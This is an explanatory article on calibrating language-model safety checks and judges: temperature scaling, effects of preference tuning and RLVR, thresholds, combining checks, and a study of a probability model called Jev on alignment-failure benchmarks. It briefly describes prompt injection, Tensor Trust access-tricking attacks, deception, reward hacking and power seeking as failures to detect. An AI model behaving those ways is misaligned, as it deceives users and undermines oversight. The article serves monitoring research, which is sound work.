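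Preference tuning has a similar effect, but it trains the model on judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these judgments and then train the language model on the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer, for example, the tuned model may give it far more than 70% of the probability. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model gives nearly all the probability to one option whether or not it is right.

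### Rescaling by a temperature

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, but the match was much worse after post-training, which included RLHF.

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had seen the same thing in Anthropic's RLHF models and found a cheap repair. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a number T before normalising, which for a yes/no check gives

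p_T = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_yes − z_no)/T)).

A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With a logit difference of 5, the original score is 0.993, and a T of 2.5 lowers it to 0.88. Kadavath and colleagues found that the same T largely fixed calibration on three different tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

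Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so a single yes/no check with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. The scaling matters when the threshold is not 0.5, or when a system adds or multiplies the scores of several checks.

A single temperature may also be too crude. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, so they predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

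### Repairing preference-tuned models

Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They used four open models, one already tuned with RLHF (Vicuna) and three with DPO. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of each model's confidence in its chosen answer, first on held-out questions from the same datasets and then on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used for recalibration.

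| Model | Same datasets: as tuned | Temperature | Fine-tuning | New test: as tuned | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on familiar data and slightly raised accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do. On the new test, temperature scaling did as well as fine-tuning or better for two models but barely helped OLMo 2.

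*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in temperature scaling. They fitted a temperature for a Llama model on one set of trivia or reading questions and applied it to others, where the ECE was on average 8.9 points worse than on the data used for fitting. A temperature fitted on one kind of traffic can be wrong for another, because the right temperature depends on how often the model is correct on that traffic.

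In their alternative, the tuned model writes an answer, and the probabilities that the pretrained version of the same model gives to those words become the confidence. A version that needs less compute learns a linear map from the tuned model's internal states to those of the pretrained one. On the TriviaQA test, this version cut the ECE of OLMo 2 from 21.2% to 3.1% without any labelled answers. So at least some of the information needed for calibration survives tuning, although the error stayed above 20% on two other question sets.

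*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also uses the pretrained model, but only to choose a temperature. Matching the tuned model's probabilities to the pretrained model's on all questions makes the tuned model underconfident, because it is usually more accurate than the pretrained model. The method therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer.

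OLMo 2's developers also published a checkpoint after each stage of tuning, so the effects of preference tuning (DPO) and RLVR can be roughly separated. Tan and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 19.6% after DPO and 21.2% after RLVR. DPO thus added 3.3 points and RLVR another 1.6, but most of the error was already there after supervised fine-tuning. These figures use the average probability of the words in an answer as the model's confidence. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence instead, the error fell over the same stages, from 30.0% to 20.5%.

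### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

A developer can fine-tune a checking model on labelled decisions in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to output the right label, using the same kind of penalty as pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model reason first and rewards it if the final label is right. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but does not include preference tuning.

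They trained each model on 500 examples, either from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, or from OpenAI's moderation set, where the model judges prompts safe or unsafe. They then tested it on the rest of the same dataset and on a related one that it had not seen, OpenBookQA for reasoning and XSTest for moderation. The RLVR method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Confidence was the probability of the verdict token. Averaged over the three model sizes, accuracy and ECE were:

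| Test (accuracy / ECE) | Before | Supervised | RLVR | RLVR with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0% / 22.6% | 76.3% / 7.4% | 79.8% / 18.7% | 78.4% / 13.1% |
| OpenBookQA (unseen) | 86.3% / 12.3% | 86.9% / 4.6% | 91.1% / 7.7% | 92.5% / 3.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.4% / 19.3% | 86.5% / 4.2% | 88.5% / 11.3% | 88.9% / 7.6% |
| XSTest (unseen) | 79.8% / 18.9% | 83.0% / 9.0% | 84.6% / 15.3% | 85.4% / 10.3% |

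RLVR gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning but much worse calibration. The RLVR models have a lower ECE than the starting models, but mostly because they make fewer mistakes. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the RLVR models come very close to that. On XSTest they were wrong 15.4% of the time, with an ECE of 15.3%.

The supervised models gave a verdict immediately, while the RLVR models reasoned first, so the gap in calibration may come from the reasoning as much as from the training method.

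### A verdict that copies the reasoning

To find the source of the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues examined the models before fine-tuning. They sampled 64 answers to each question, and the verdict token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of them, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows, and these models hardly ever gave hesitant verdicts. This seems to be only part of the explanation, since a reward for correct labels would not have favoured hesitant verdicts even if they had been common.

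A second experiment tested what determines the verdict token. The researchers took a question on which the model had confidently chosen one label, removed its reasoning, and inserted reasoning from another question that had led to the opposite label. The verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was again close to 1. If the model had reconsidered the question, it should have been uncertain, because the inserted reasoning was about a different question. The verdict token apparently copies the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to a label, so it can be near 100% even if the reasoning is wrong.

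RLVR therefore mostly preserved overconfidence that these models already had, but it can also make a model more overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence also rose.

As a remedy, Yaldiz and colleagues still train the reasoning with GRPO but give the verdict token its own target. If the verdict is right, the target is full confidence in it. If it is wrong, the target is equal probability for every option, which is 0.5 each for a yes/no check. They do not push a wrong verdict's probability any lower, because the model might then write a label that contradicts its own reasoning.

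For a yes/no check, the average target equals the model's probability only when that probability is calibrated. Suppose the correct answer after some piece of reasoning is "yes" 80% of the time, and the model samples "yes" with probability q. When it samples "yes", the average target for "yes" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. When it samples "no", the average target for "yes" is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The overall average is 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), which equals q only at q = 0.8.

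In practice the models were still not perfectly calibrated. The paper reports that ECE fell by up to 9 points, but the largest reduction in its results is 8.4 points, for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, and the average over all twelve comparisons is 4.8. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning still had lower ECE on three of the four tests. The experiments cover only one model family, up to 8 billion parameters.

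### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model write down its confidence as a number and to include that number in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a stated confidence q, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

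The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 1.0 earns 0.40 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.45, and stating 0.7 earns 0.49. In general, stating the true probability p earns p² on average, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every penalty has this property. With the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports that confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a stated confidence of zero, which earns 0.

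Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary RLVR and 62.1% with RLCR, but the ECE was 37% with RLVR and 3% with RLCR. On six other datasets, the ECE was 40% for the untrained model, 46% with RLVR and 21% with RLCR. The 21% is a large improvement but still poor. Changing the reward lowered the ECE much more than changing the prompt did. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE from 37% to 34%.

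Confidence written as a number is a coarse measure, however. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) found that models use only a handful of different values, so many right and wrong answers tie, which makes ranking answers by confidence less accurate. The paper's method goes back to reading logits. It reserves two special tokens for high and low confidence, normalises over the pair as for "yes" and "no", and trains the resulting probability directly. On mathematics and code, it had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps stated confidence but also uses confidence expressed during the reasoning.

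None of these experiments trained a model to detect policy violations. RLCR's confidence is the chance that the model's own answer is right, so a "no violation" verdict with a confidence of 0.9 would correspond to a 10% chance of a violation.

### Reasoning at very low false alarm rates

Because nearly all live traffic is harmless, a check often has to run at a false alarm rate of 1% or less. Chegini and colleagues tested whether writing out reasoning before the verdict helps at such low rates. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on safety labels and ran it on nine test sets, with and without the reasoning.

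With reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, the model caught 76.9% of violations but flagged 15.3% of harmless texts. At a threshold high enough that it flagged at most 1% of harmless texts, it caught only 13.8% of violations. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same false alarm rate, although its overall accuracy was lower. QwQ-32B, a larger model built for reasoning, caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

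Reasoning pushes the model's scores to the extremes, and harmless texts that it misjudges end up among its most confident flags. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and read the verdict at that point, the probability of "unsafe" for one harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. This fits what Yaldiz and colleagues found, which is that the verdict matches whatever the reasoning concludes.

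Having QwQ-32B write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 did not solve the problem. The model caught 15.5% of violations with reasoning and 10.0% without, and on several test sets it caught none.

Reasoning sometimes helps. Chegini and colleagues also had models detect answers that a source document does not support. On a COVID-19 dataset, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of these answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, at the same 1% false alarm rate. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised detection to 79.2%. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but a developer who only compares accuracy would not notice the problem.

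### Damage to calibration and damage to ranking

Applying a temperature keeps a check's scores in the same order, as does any rescaling that always turns a higher original score into a higher new one. Such rescaling can calibrate the probabilities, but it cannot change the AUROC or the share of violations caught at a given false alarm rate. The drop from 40.0% to 13.8% comes from worse ranking, so no such rescaling would undo it.

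Two baselines in the HotpotQA experiment of Damani and colleagues show the difference. The average probability of the words in the answer had a very poor ECE of 36%, but its AUROC of 0.72 was the highest in the comparison, so rescaling could turn it into a useful score. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states looked much better calibrated, with an ECE of 10%, but its AUROC of 0.55 was barely above chance, so it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

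Rounding can also erase the ranking of overconfident scores. Software that stores two decimals saves both 0.996 and 0.9999 as 1.00, and their order can't be recovered unless the logits were also saved.

A change in the base rate also damages calibration. Suppose a check is calibrated on a test set where half of the texts are violations, and it gives a text a 0.95 probability of being a violation, or odds of 19 to 1. If only one text in 1,000 is a violation in live traffic, and the check otherwise behaves the same, the odds become 19 to 999, a probability of about 2%. The right correction is to subtract a constant from every logit difference, not to apply a temperature, though both preserve the order of the texts.

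### Five overconfident checks

Once a system combines several scores, calibration also affects ranking. Suppose two checks of one rule give text A scores of 0.99 and 0.3, and text B scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Multiplying the odds gives 42 to 1 for A and 9 to 1 for B. Suppose the first check is overconfident and needs a temperature of 2.5. The correction doesn't change how either check ranks the two texts, but the combined odds become 2.7 to 1 for A and 4.1 to 1 for B, so B now ranks higher.

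Overconfidence also grows when scores are multiplied. Suppose five checks judge the same rule on traffic where half the texts are violations. Four score a text at 0.95 and one scores it at 0.05. All five are overconfident and need a temperature of 2.5, which turns 0.95 into 0.76 and 0.05 into 0.24.

| | Raw scores | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Four checks | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Fifth check | 0.05 | 0.24 |
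| Combined by multiplying odds | 0.99985 | 0.972 |
| Combined by averaging | 0.77 | 0.66 |

If the checks' errors are independent, multiplying the odds is the right way to combine calibrated scores at this base rate. The dissenting check cancels one of the other four, so the raw scores give odds of 19³, or 6,859, to 1 against the text being harmless, while the repaired scores give only 34 to 1. A single raw score of 0.95 understates the chance that the text is harmless by a factor of about 5 (5% instead of 24%), but the raw product understates it by a factor of almost 200 (0.015% instead of 2.8%). If the checks tend to make the same mistakes, even 34 to 1 is too high.

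The same thing happens with checks for different rules. If five checks each give a text a 98% chance of complying, multiplying those probabilities gives a 90% chance that it breaks no rule. If the correct probability for each is 94%, the product is only 73%.

Averaging the scores is safer because it doesn't compound their overconfidence, though it doesn't remove it either. The average is overconfident by the mean of the individual amounts. If five checks always give the same score, and that score is 0.95 when it should be 0.76, their average is still 0.95. When checks disagree, the average moves towards the middle, which can offset some of the overconfidence or go too far and make the average underconfident. In the example with independent errors, even the raw average of 0.77 is far below the correct 0.97.

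Experiments show that averaging can help. When Damani and colleagues had their RLCR model analyse the same answer several times, averaging its stated confidences improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model usually gave similar numbers each time. Chegini and colleagues got a larger gain by averaging scores from two modes, with and without reasoning, which made different mistakes.

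## Setting thresholds for many questions: the Jev study

Models tuned to write text tend to give overconfident verdicts, so one alternative is to train a model only to give probabilities. TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, released such a model, Jev, in September 2026. A developer sends Jev one input with a list of questions. TypeSafe's *Introduction* describes three types of question. "Noul" returns the probability that a statement is true, "Choice" picks from a list of options, and "Score" places the input on a scale. In an example from Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), Jev read a support ticket about failed payouts and gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund.

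Jev answers all the questions in one call, and no answer influences another, unlike a language model that writes its labels one after another. Errors on different questions can still occur on the same items, because the same model reads the same text for every question.

Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, promises "calibrated probabilities" for $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not disclosed how it works. It has published neither a model card nor the weights (Botmonster Tech, *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how*, 2026), so outsiders can test the calibration claim only by sending Jev questions.

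### The benchmark and its labels

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test in *Just Ask Jev*. They measured how well Jev detects ten kinds of alignment failure, meaning language model behaviour that developers try to prevent. The ten are sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, prompt injection, hallucination, privacy violations, social bias, reward hacking, concealed uncertainty and power seeking. The researchers collected 7,193 items by running one of five small open models on each of 44 existing benchmarks for these failures. The models have 2 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail in ways harder to detect.

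Each item has a label stating whether the failure occurred. A fixed rule produces the labels on 20 benchmarks, and a language model produces them on 24. Guo and colleagues count labels as validated if they follow mechanically from a known correct answer, or if someone has measured how well the scorer agrees with humans. Eleven benchmarks meet this standard and 25 do not.

The labels of the other eight have known problems, which the researchers found by reading items where Jev and the label disagreed. One benchmark tests for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data. It counts a failure only if the model obeys the instruction and gets the injected task right. In 83 of its 89 "non-failures", the model had obeyed but answered wrongly. Jev's AUROC on this benchmark was 0.231, far worse than chance, but rose to 0.975 with corrected labels. The 0.975 is a rough estimate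 because only seven non-failures remained.

For most benchmarks, Guo and colleagues asked one generic yes/no question, such as whether the response exhibits a certain behaviour, and filled in a short description of that behaviour. The results below cover the 31 benchmarks that had such a question and at least five items of each class.

### Ranking

Jev's median AUROC was 0.886. Without any labelled examples, it ranked items better than two simple baselines on 25 of the 31 benchmarks. One baseline used response length, and the other was a word-count classifier trained on labels from the same benchmark.

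Jev's median score was 0.949 on benchmarks with unvalidated labels and 0.872 on those with validated ones. Jev could make the same mistakes as the language models that produced many of the unvalidated labels, which would inflate its score. But its median on benchmarks with these model-produced labels was 0.906, and the difference from 0.872 is small enough to be chance.

The evidence is better on StrongREJECT, a set of responses to harmful requests, where five people had rated each of 1,360 responses. Guo and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev's verdicts had a kappa of 0.809 with the human labels, compared with 0.811 for the benchmark's own judge, which is based on GPT-4o-mini. Jev ranked the responses better than that judge, with an AUROC of 0.971 compared with 0.929. On the 19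 benchmarks that use a paid language model as judge, one pass cost $0.30 with Jev and $18.96 with the judges.

### Calibration across and within benchmarks

When Guo and colleagues pooled all the items, Jev looked well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.047, but the median ECE within single benchmarks was 0.168.

Some of that is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated check has an ECE above zero on a small test set. If a perfectly calibrated check gives 20 items a score of 0.5, the observed failure rate will differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average. To measure this effect, the researchers drew random labels that matched Jev's probabilities. Perfect calibration would have produced a median ECE of 0.074. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's ECE was higher than in 95% of these simulations, so Jev is miscalibrated on most of them.

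Pooling can hide such errors completely. Suppose a check gives a score of 0.3 to 100 texts under rule A and to another 100 under rule B. If 10 of the first group and 50 of the second are violations, the pooled frequency is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The pooled ECE is zero, but the ECE for each rule is 0.2.

Jev's errors follow this pattern. Across all the items in the calibration analysis, its mean score was 0.344 and the share of failures was 0.362. Within a benchmark, the mean score missed the share of failures by a median of 0.125. A calibrated check cannot do this, because if its scores match the observed frequencies at every level, their average must match the base rate. The difference also sets a floor for the ECE. With w as a bin's share of the items, o as its observed frequency of failures and s as its mean score,

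ECE = Σ w·|o − s| ≥ |Σ w·(o − s)| = |base rate − mean score|.

The most extreme case is the social bias benchmarks, where failures made up 89.7% of the items but Jev's mean score was only 35.1%. The ECE of 0.546 equals the gap between these figures, so the scores were too low at practically every level. On jailbreaks, the ECE was only 0.040.

In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that no such model can be calibrated for every company, because it gives the same email the same score whatever the company's mix of email. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them on labelled examples. This recommendation fits the benchmark results well.

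Jev's calibration also depended on the type of question. Its yes/no scores were too close to the middle within most benchmarks, while its Choice probabilities were too extreme. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found the same overconfidence when Jev sorted messages into 77 categories. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. A single temperature fitted on 50 labels cut the calibration error by a third. The yes/no scores would usually need a temperature below 1 to spread them out. Failures that score below 0.5 would still be on the wrong side of that threshold.

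### Why a threshold of 0.5 fails

One benchmark is based on the game Tensor Trust, in which players try to trick a model into granting access. Jev ranked the benchmark's 300 items very well, with an AUROC of 0.953, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.095. Assuming it raised few false alarms, it caught only about 5% of the failures. With a threshold fitted to this benchmark, its F1 was 0.928. Flagging every item would have given an F1 of 0.627. On 8 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev with a threshold of 0.5 did no better than flagging every item.

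A system that applies a threshold of 0.5 to every question, as Oscar does by default, is therefore strict on some rules and lax on others without anyone choosing this.

A standard correction that needs no labels estimates the base rate from the scores, rescales the scores to match, and repeats until the estimate settles. On Jev, it lowered the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.690 or 0.571, depending on the starting rate. The method assumes that only the proportion of failures differs between benchmarks. If a question instead leads Jev to score all items low, the method will estimate that failures are rare and lower the scores further.

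### The threshold that maximises F1

The threshold with the highest F1 was below 0.5 on most benchmarks, with a median of 0.35. For a perfectly calibrated check, the best threshold for F1 is half of the best achievable F1, so it is at most 0.5, a result that Guo and colleagues take from Lipton and colleagues (2014). The low thresholds alone therefore do not show that the scores are too low.

The proof is short. Let T be the number of violations that a check catches, and let D be the number of texts it flags plus the number of violations that exist. Then F1 = 2T/D. Now suppose the check also flags one more text, with a calibrated probability p of being a violation. On average, T rises by p and D rises by 1, so the new F1 is about 2(T + p)/(D + 1). This is higher than 2T/D exactly when

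p·D > T, or p > T/D = F1/2.

Flagging another text therefore raises F1 as long as its probability is above half the current F1. At the best threshold, no further change raises F1, so that threshold is half the best F1. The best possible F1 on a typical benchmark here was 0.849, which gives a threshold of 0.42 for calibrated scores, slightly above the observed 0.35.

This result also makes F1 a strange target for a live system. Suppose a check is useless and gives every text a score equal to the base rate b. Flagging everything then has an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), so the threshold is half of that, b/(1 + b), which is less than b. Every text scores above the threshold, so maximizing F1 means flagging them all, even if only one text in 1,000 is a violation.

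### A threshold based on costs

A better approach is to decide how bad each error is. Let c_FA be the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a missed violation. If a text has a calibrated probability p of being a violation, flagging it costs (1 − p)·c_FA on average and letting it through costs p·c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_FA/(c_FA + c_miss).

If a false alarm takes a reviewer one minute and a miss does as much damage as 99 lost minutes, the threshold is 1/100. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

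The formula also shows what a given threshold implies about the relative harm of misses and false alarms. A threshold of 0.42 implies that a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. For a weak check with a best F1 of 0.2, the F1 rule gives a threshold of 0.1, which implies that a miss is nine times as bad. But the harm of a missed violation does not depend on how good the check is.

The cost formula needs calibrated probabilities, which Jev does not reliably provide for individual rules. A developer can instead try many thresholds on labelled texts, weighted to match the live base rate, and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

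### Thresholds fitted on a few labels

Guo and colleagues tested how many labels it takes to find a good threshold, using F1 as the target. In the cross-validated version, they chose the threshold for each half of the items using the other half.

| Threshold | Median F1, all 31 benchmarks | Median F1, 8 with validated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.721 |
| Fitted on 10 items | 0.793 | 0.684 |
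| Cross-validated | 0.822 | 0.694 |

More labels added little. The median was 0.797 with 20 items and 0.803 with 50, though the 50-item figure leaves out five small benchmarks.

Most of the gain came from four benchmarks with rule-based labels, including two based on Tensor Trust. Their median F1 rose from 0.535 to 0.906 with cross-validation. On benchmarks that used a language model as judge, the typical gain was 0.052, which may be due to chance.

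On benchmarks with validated labels, fitting a threshold on ten items lowered F1 by a median of 0.025. The default of 0.5 was already about right for these benchmarks, so fitting mostly added noise. Ten items contain perhaps three or four failures, so one borderline case can move the threshold a long way. Guo and colleagues recommend fitting on ten labels in general. Their results on validated labels do not support this as a default, though eight benchmarks are too few to refute it. A cautious developer could keep 0.5 unless the labelled items show an obvious problem, such as most of the failures scoring below it.

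Thresholds are harder to fit for live traffic, where violations can be rare. If one text in 1,000 is a violation, ten random texts will include a violation only about 1% of the time. A developer has to search for violations or write some, so the labelled set has a much higher base rate than the traffic. The threshold with the best F1 on that set will probably be too low for live use. False alarm and miss rates depend less on the share of violations in the set, so choosing the threshold from those measured rates is safer.

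Changing the threshold cannot fix some errors. On the StrongREJECT responses written by GPT-3.5, Jev's agreement with humans had a kappa of 0.668, compared with 0.790 for the benchmark's own judge. The best threshold for those responses raised Jev's kappa only to 0.688.

### Soft and hard combination

TypeSafe advises developers to split a complex judgment into narrow questions and combine the answers in code. Guo and colleagues tested 15 to 40 ways of scoring each benchmark, some with one question and some with several. Soft combination keeps the probabilities and takes, for example, their mean, maximum or product. Hard combination first turns each probability into a yes or no, using a threshold of 0.5, then applies a logical rule such as "A and B" or "A or B".

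Suppose a text breaks a rule only if it reveals a medical diagnosis and also identifies the patient. Text A scores 0.55 on both questions, and text B scores 0.98 and 0.45. The hard rule flags A and clears B. If the scores are calibrated and independent, multiplying them gives the probability of a violation, which is 0.30 for A and 0.44 for B, so the hard rule flags the less likely violation.

The maximum score is the soft counterpart of the any-flag rule. It reaches a threshold exactly when at least one score does, so the two make the same decisions when they use the same threshold. The product of the scores corresponds to the all-flag rule but needs a lower threshold, because three scores of 0.75 have a product of only 0.42.

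In the experiments, hard combination, which cuts each answer at 0.5 before combining them, had a lower AUROC than the best single question on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with a median drop of 0.137 over all ten. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a yes/no result can't rank two flagged texts. For a single Choice question, throwing away the probabilities lowered AUROC by 0.084 on average but hardly changed F1 at a threshold of 0.5, since the decisions were almost the same. With several questions, however, F1 also fell, on 9 of 12 benchmarks and by a median of 0.076, so cutting the answers first made the decisions worse as well as the ranking.

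Soft combination avoided this loss but brought no general gain. It worked best on a few benchmarks, such as one about leaked secrets, where the top strategy was taking the maximum score from three questions about disclosure. Across all benchmarks, the best strategy with several questions did no better than the best with one, with a median difference of 0.000 in AUROC and −0.001 in F1. TypeSafe's advice to split questions therefore did little for accuracy here, though separate answers can still show which part of a rule a text broke.

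Asking the same question in several wordings and averaging the answers did not help much either. The average had an AUROC 0.003 higher than a typical single wording and 0.008 lower than the best one. Different wordings probably produce errors on the same items, so averaging cancels few of them.

### Picking the best of many questions

Since extra questions cost almost nothing, a developer might ask forty and keep whichever works best on the test set. The chosen question's test score will then exaggerate its accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 20 questions on 100 texts, and each question is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 87% by luck alone.

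Guo and colleagues avoided this by choosing a question on one half of the items and scoring it on the other. They used "selection inflation" to mean the gap between that score and the score of the best question on the second half. When they chose among all strategies, the median inflation for AUROC was 0.014, but it was about 0.13 on two benchmarks with fewer than 45 items. For F1, the median was 0.039 and the maximum was 0.176.

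With this precaution, questions written for each benchmark beat the best generic version by a median of only 0.006 in AUROC, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.015. They did better on 24 benchmarks and worse on 11. Without the precaution, their measured performance would have been 0.008 too high, which is more than the 0.006 gain.

On StrongREJECT, the question of whether the response gave substantive help agreed with the human labels better than the generic question did, with a kappa of 0.868 compared with 0.809. On another set of human-labelled responses, from HarmBench, it was no better than the generic question. It seems to match StrongREJECT's particular definition of a harmful response.

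### One false alarm budget for twenty rules

Suppose an operator checks 100,000 texts against twenty rules and flags a text if any check fires. Ten texts break each rule, and no text breaks more than one, so 200 texts break a rule. The reviewers can handle 1,000 false alarms, or about 1% of the harmless texts.

The combined false alarm rate can never exceed the sum of the individual rates, however the errors overlap, so the operator can stay within the budget by choosing twenty rates that add up to 1%. An equal split gives each rule 0.05%, or 50 false alarms. To find each threshold, the operator sorts the texts by their score for that rule and labels them from the highest score down until 50 harmless ones have been found. The scores do not need to be calibrated.

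An equal split makes sense if all violations are equally harmful and all checks equally good. Suppose instead that a miss costs 10 units for five severe rules and 1 unit for the other fifteen. Moving a false alarm from one rule to another reduces the total cost whenever it prevents more harm there. At the best split, one more false alarm would prevent the same expected harm under every rule. With calibrated scores, this means using the cost formula for each rule,

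t_i = λ/(λ + c_i),

where c_i is the cost of a miss under rule i and λ is a price per false alarm, which is the same for all rules. The operator raises λ until the total number of false alarms fits the budget.

As an illustration, suppose every check catches a share a^(1/8) of violations when its false alarm rate is a. The AUROC of this curve is 8/9, or about 0.889, close to Jev's median.

| | Equal split | Split by cost |
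|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate, each severe rule | 0.05% | 0.164% |
| False alarm rate, each other rule | 0.05% | 0.012% |
| Severe violations caught | 38.7% | 44.9% |
| Other violations caught | 38.7% | 32.3% |
| Total cost of misses | 399 | 377 |

Splitting by cost catches about three more of the severe violations and ten fewer of the others. The total cost falls by only 5%, because the share of violations a check catches rises slowly as it is allowed more false alarms. The gain can be larger if the checks differ in quality, since an equal split allows a check that can hardly rank texts as many false alarms as a very good one.

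In this example λ is 0.034, so the thresholds for calibrated scores would be about 0.003 for the severe rules and 0.033 for the others. These are low because each rule applies to only one text in 10,000 and a false alarm matters much less than a miss. On a typical benchmark, Jev's mean score differed from the base rate by 0.125, nearly four times the higher threshold. The operator should therefore set Jev's thresholds by counting false alarms among the top-scoring texts, as in the equal split, rather than by using the formula.

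If the checks often raise false alarms on the same texts, the combined rate will be below 1%. The operator can measure this rate on harmless traffic and lower the thresholds until it reaches 1%. These thresholds and rates apply only to the model version that produced the scores. Guo and colleagues tested version 1.13.0, and TypeSafe has since released 1.14, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). The company lets developers request a particular version but does not say how long it will stay available, so an operator should keep the labelled texts in order to set the thresholds again.

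## A panel of nine models that carried about two votes

Averaging Jev's answers to several wordings of one question hardly improved them, probably because the same model read the same text each time. Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, so a majority vote among them could cancel more errors. Kohli, a researcher at Apple, tested this idea in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

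The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged every item in a separate call, with the same prompt.

The items came from four datasets, with 1,000 from each. Three of the datasets test language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it decides which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two events. Each language inference item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as the right answer. The items from each of these datasets were spread evenly over low, medium and high disagreement among people. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

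### The effective number of votes

For each judge, Kohli recorded which items it got wrong, then computed phi for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI the average phi was 0.391.

The variance formula for correlated voters turns this figure into a number of votes. Setting it equal to p(1 − p)/n, the variance with n independent judges, gives the effective number of votes in a panel of k judges:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)·phi).

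For nine judges, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. As k grows, n approaches a limit of 1/phi, which is about 2.6 here. A tenth judge with the same average correlation would add only 0.03 effective votes. Groups of five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average.

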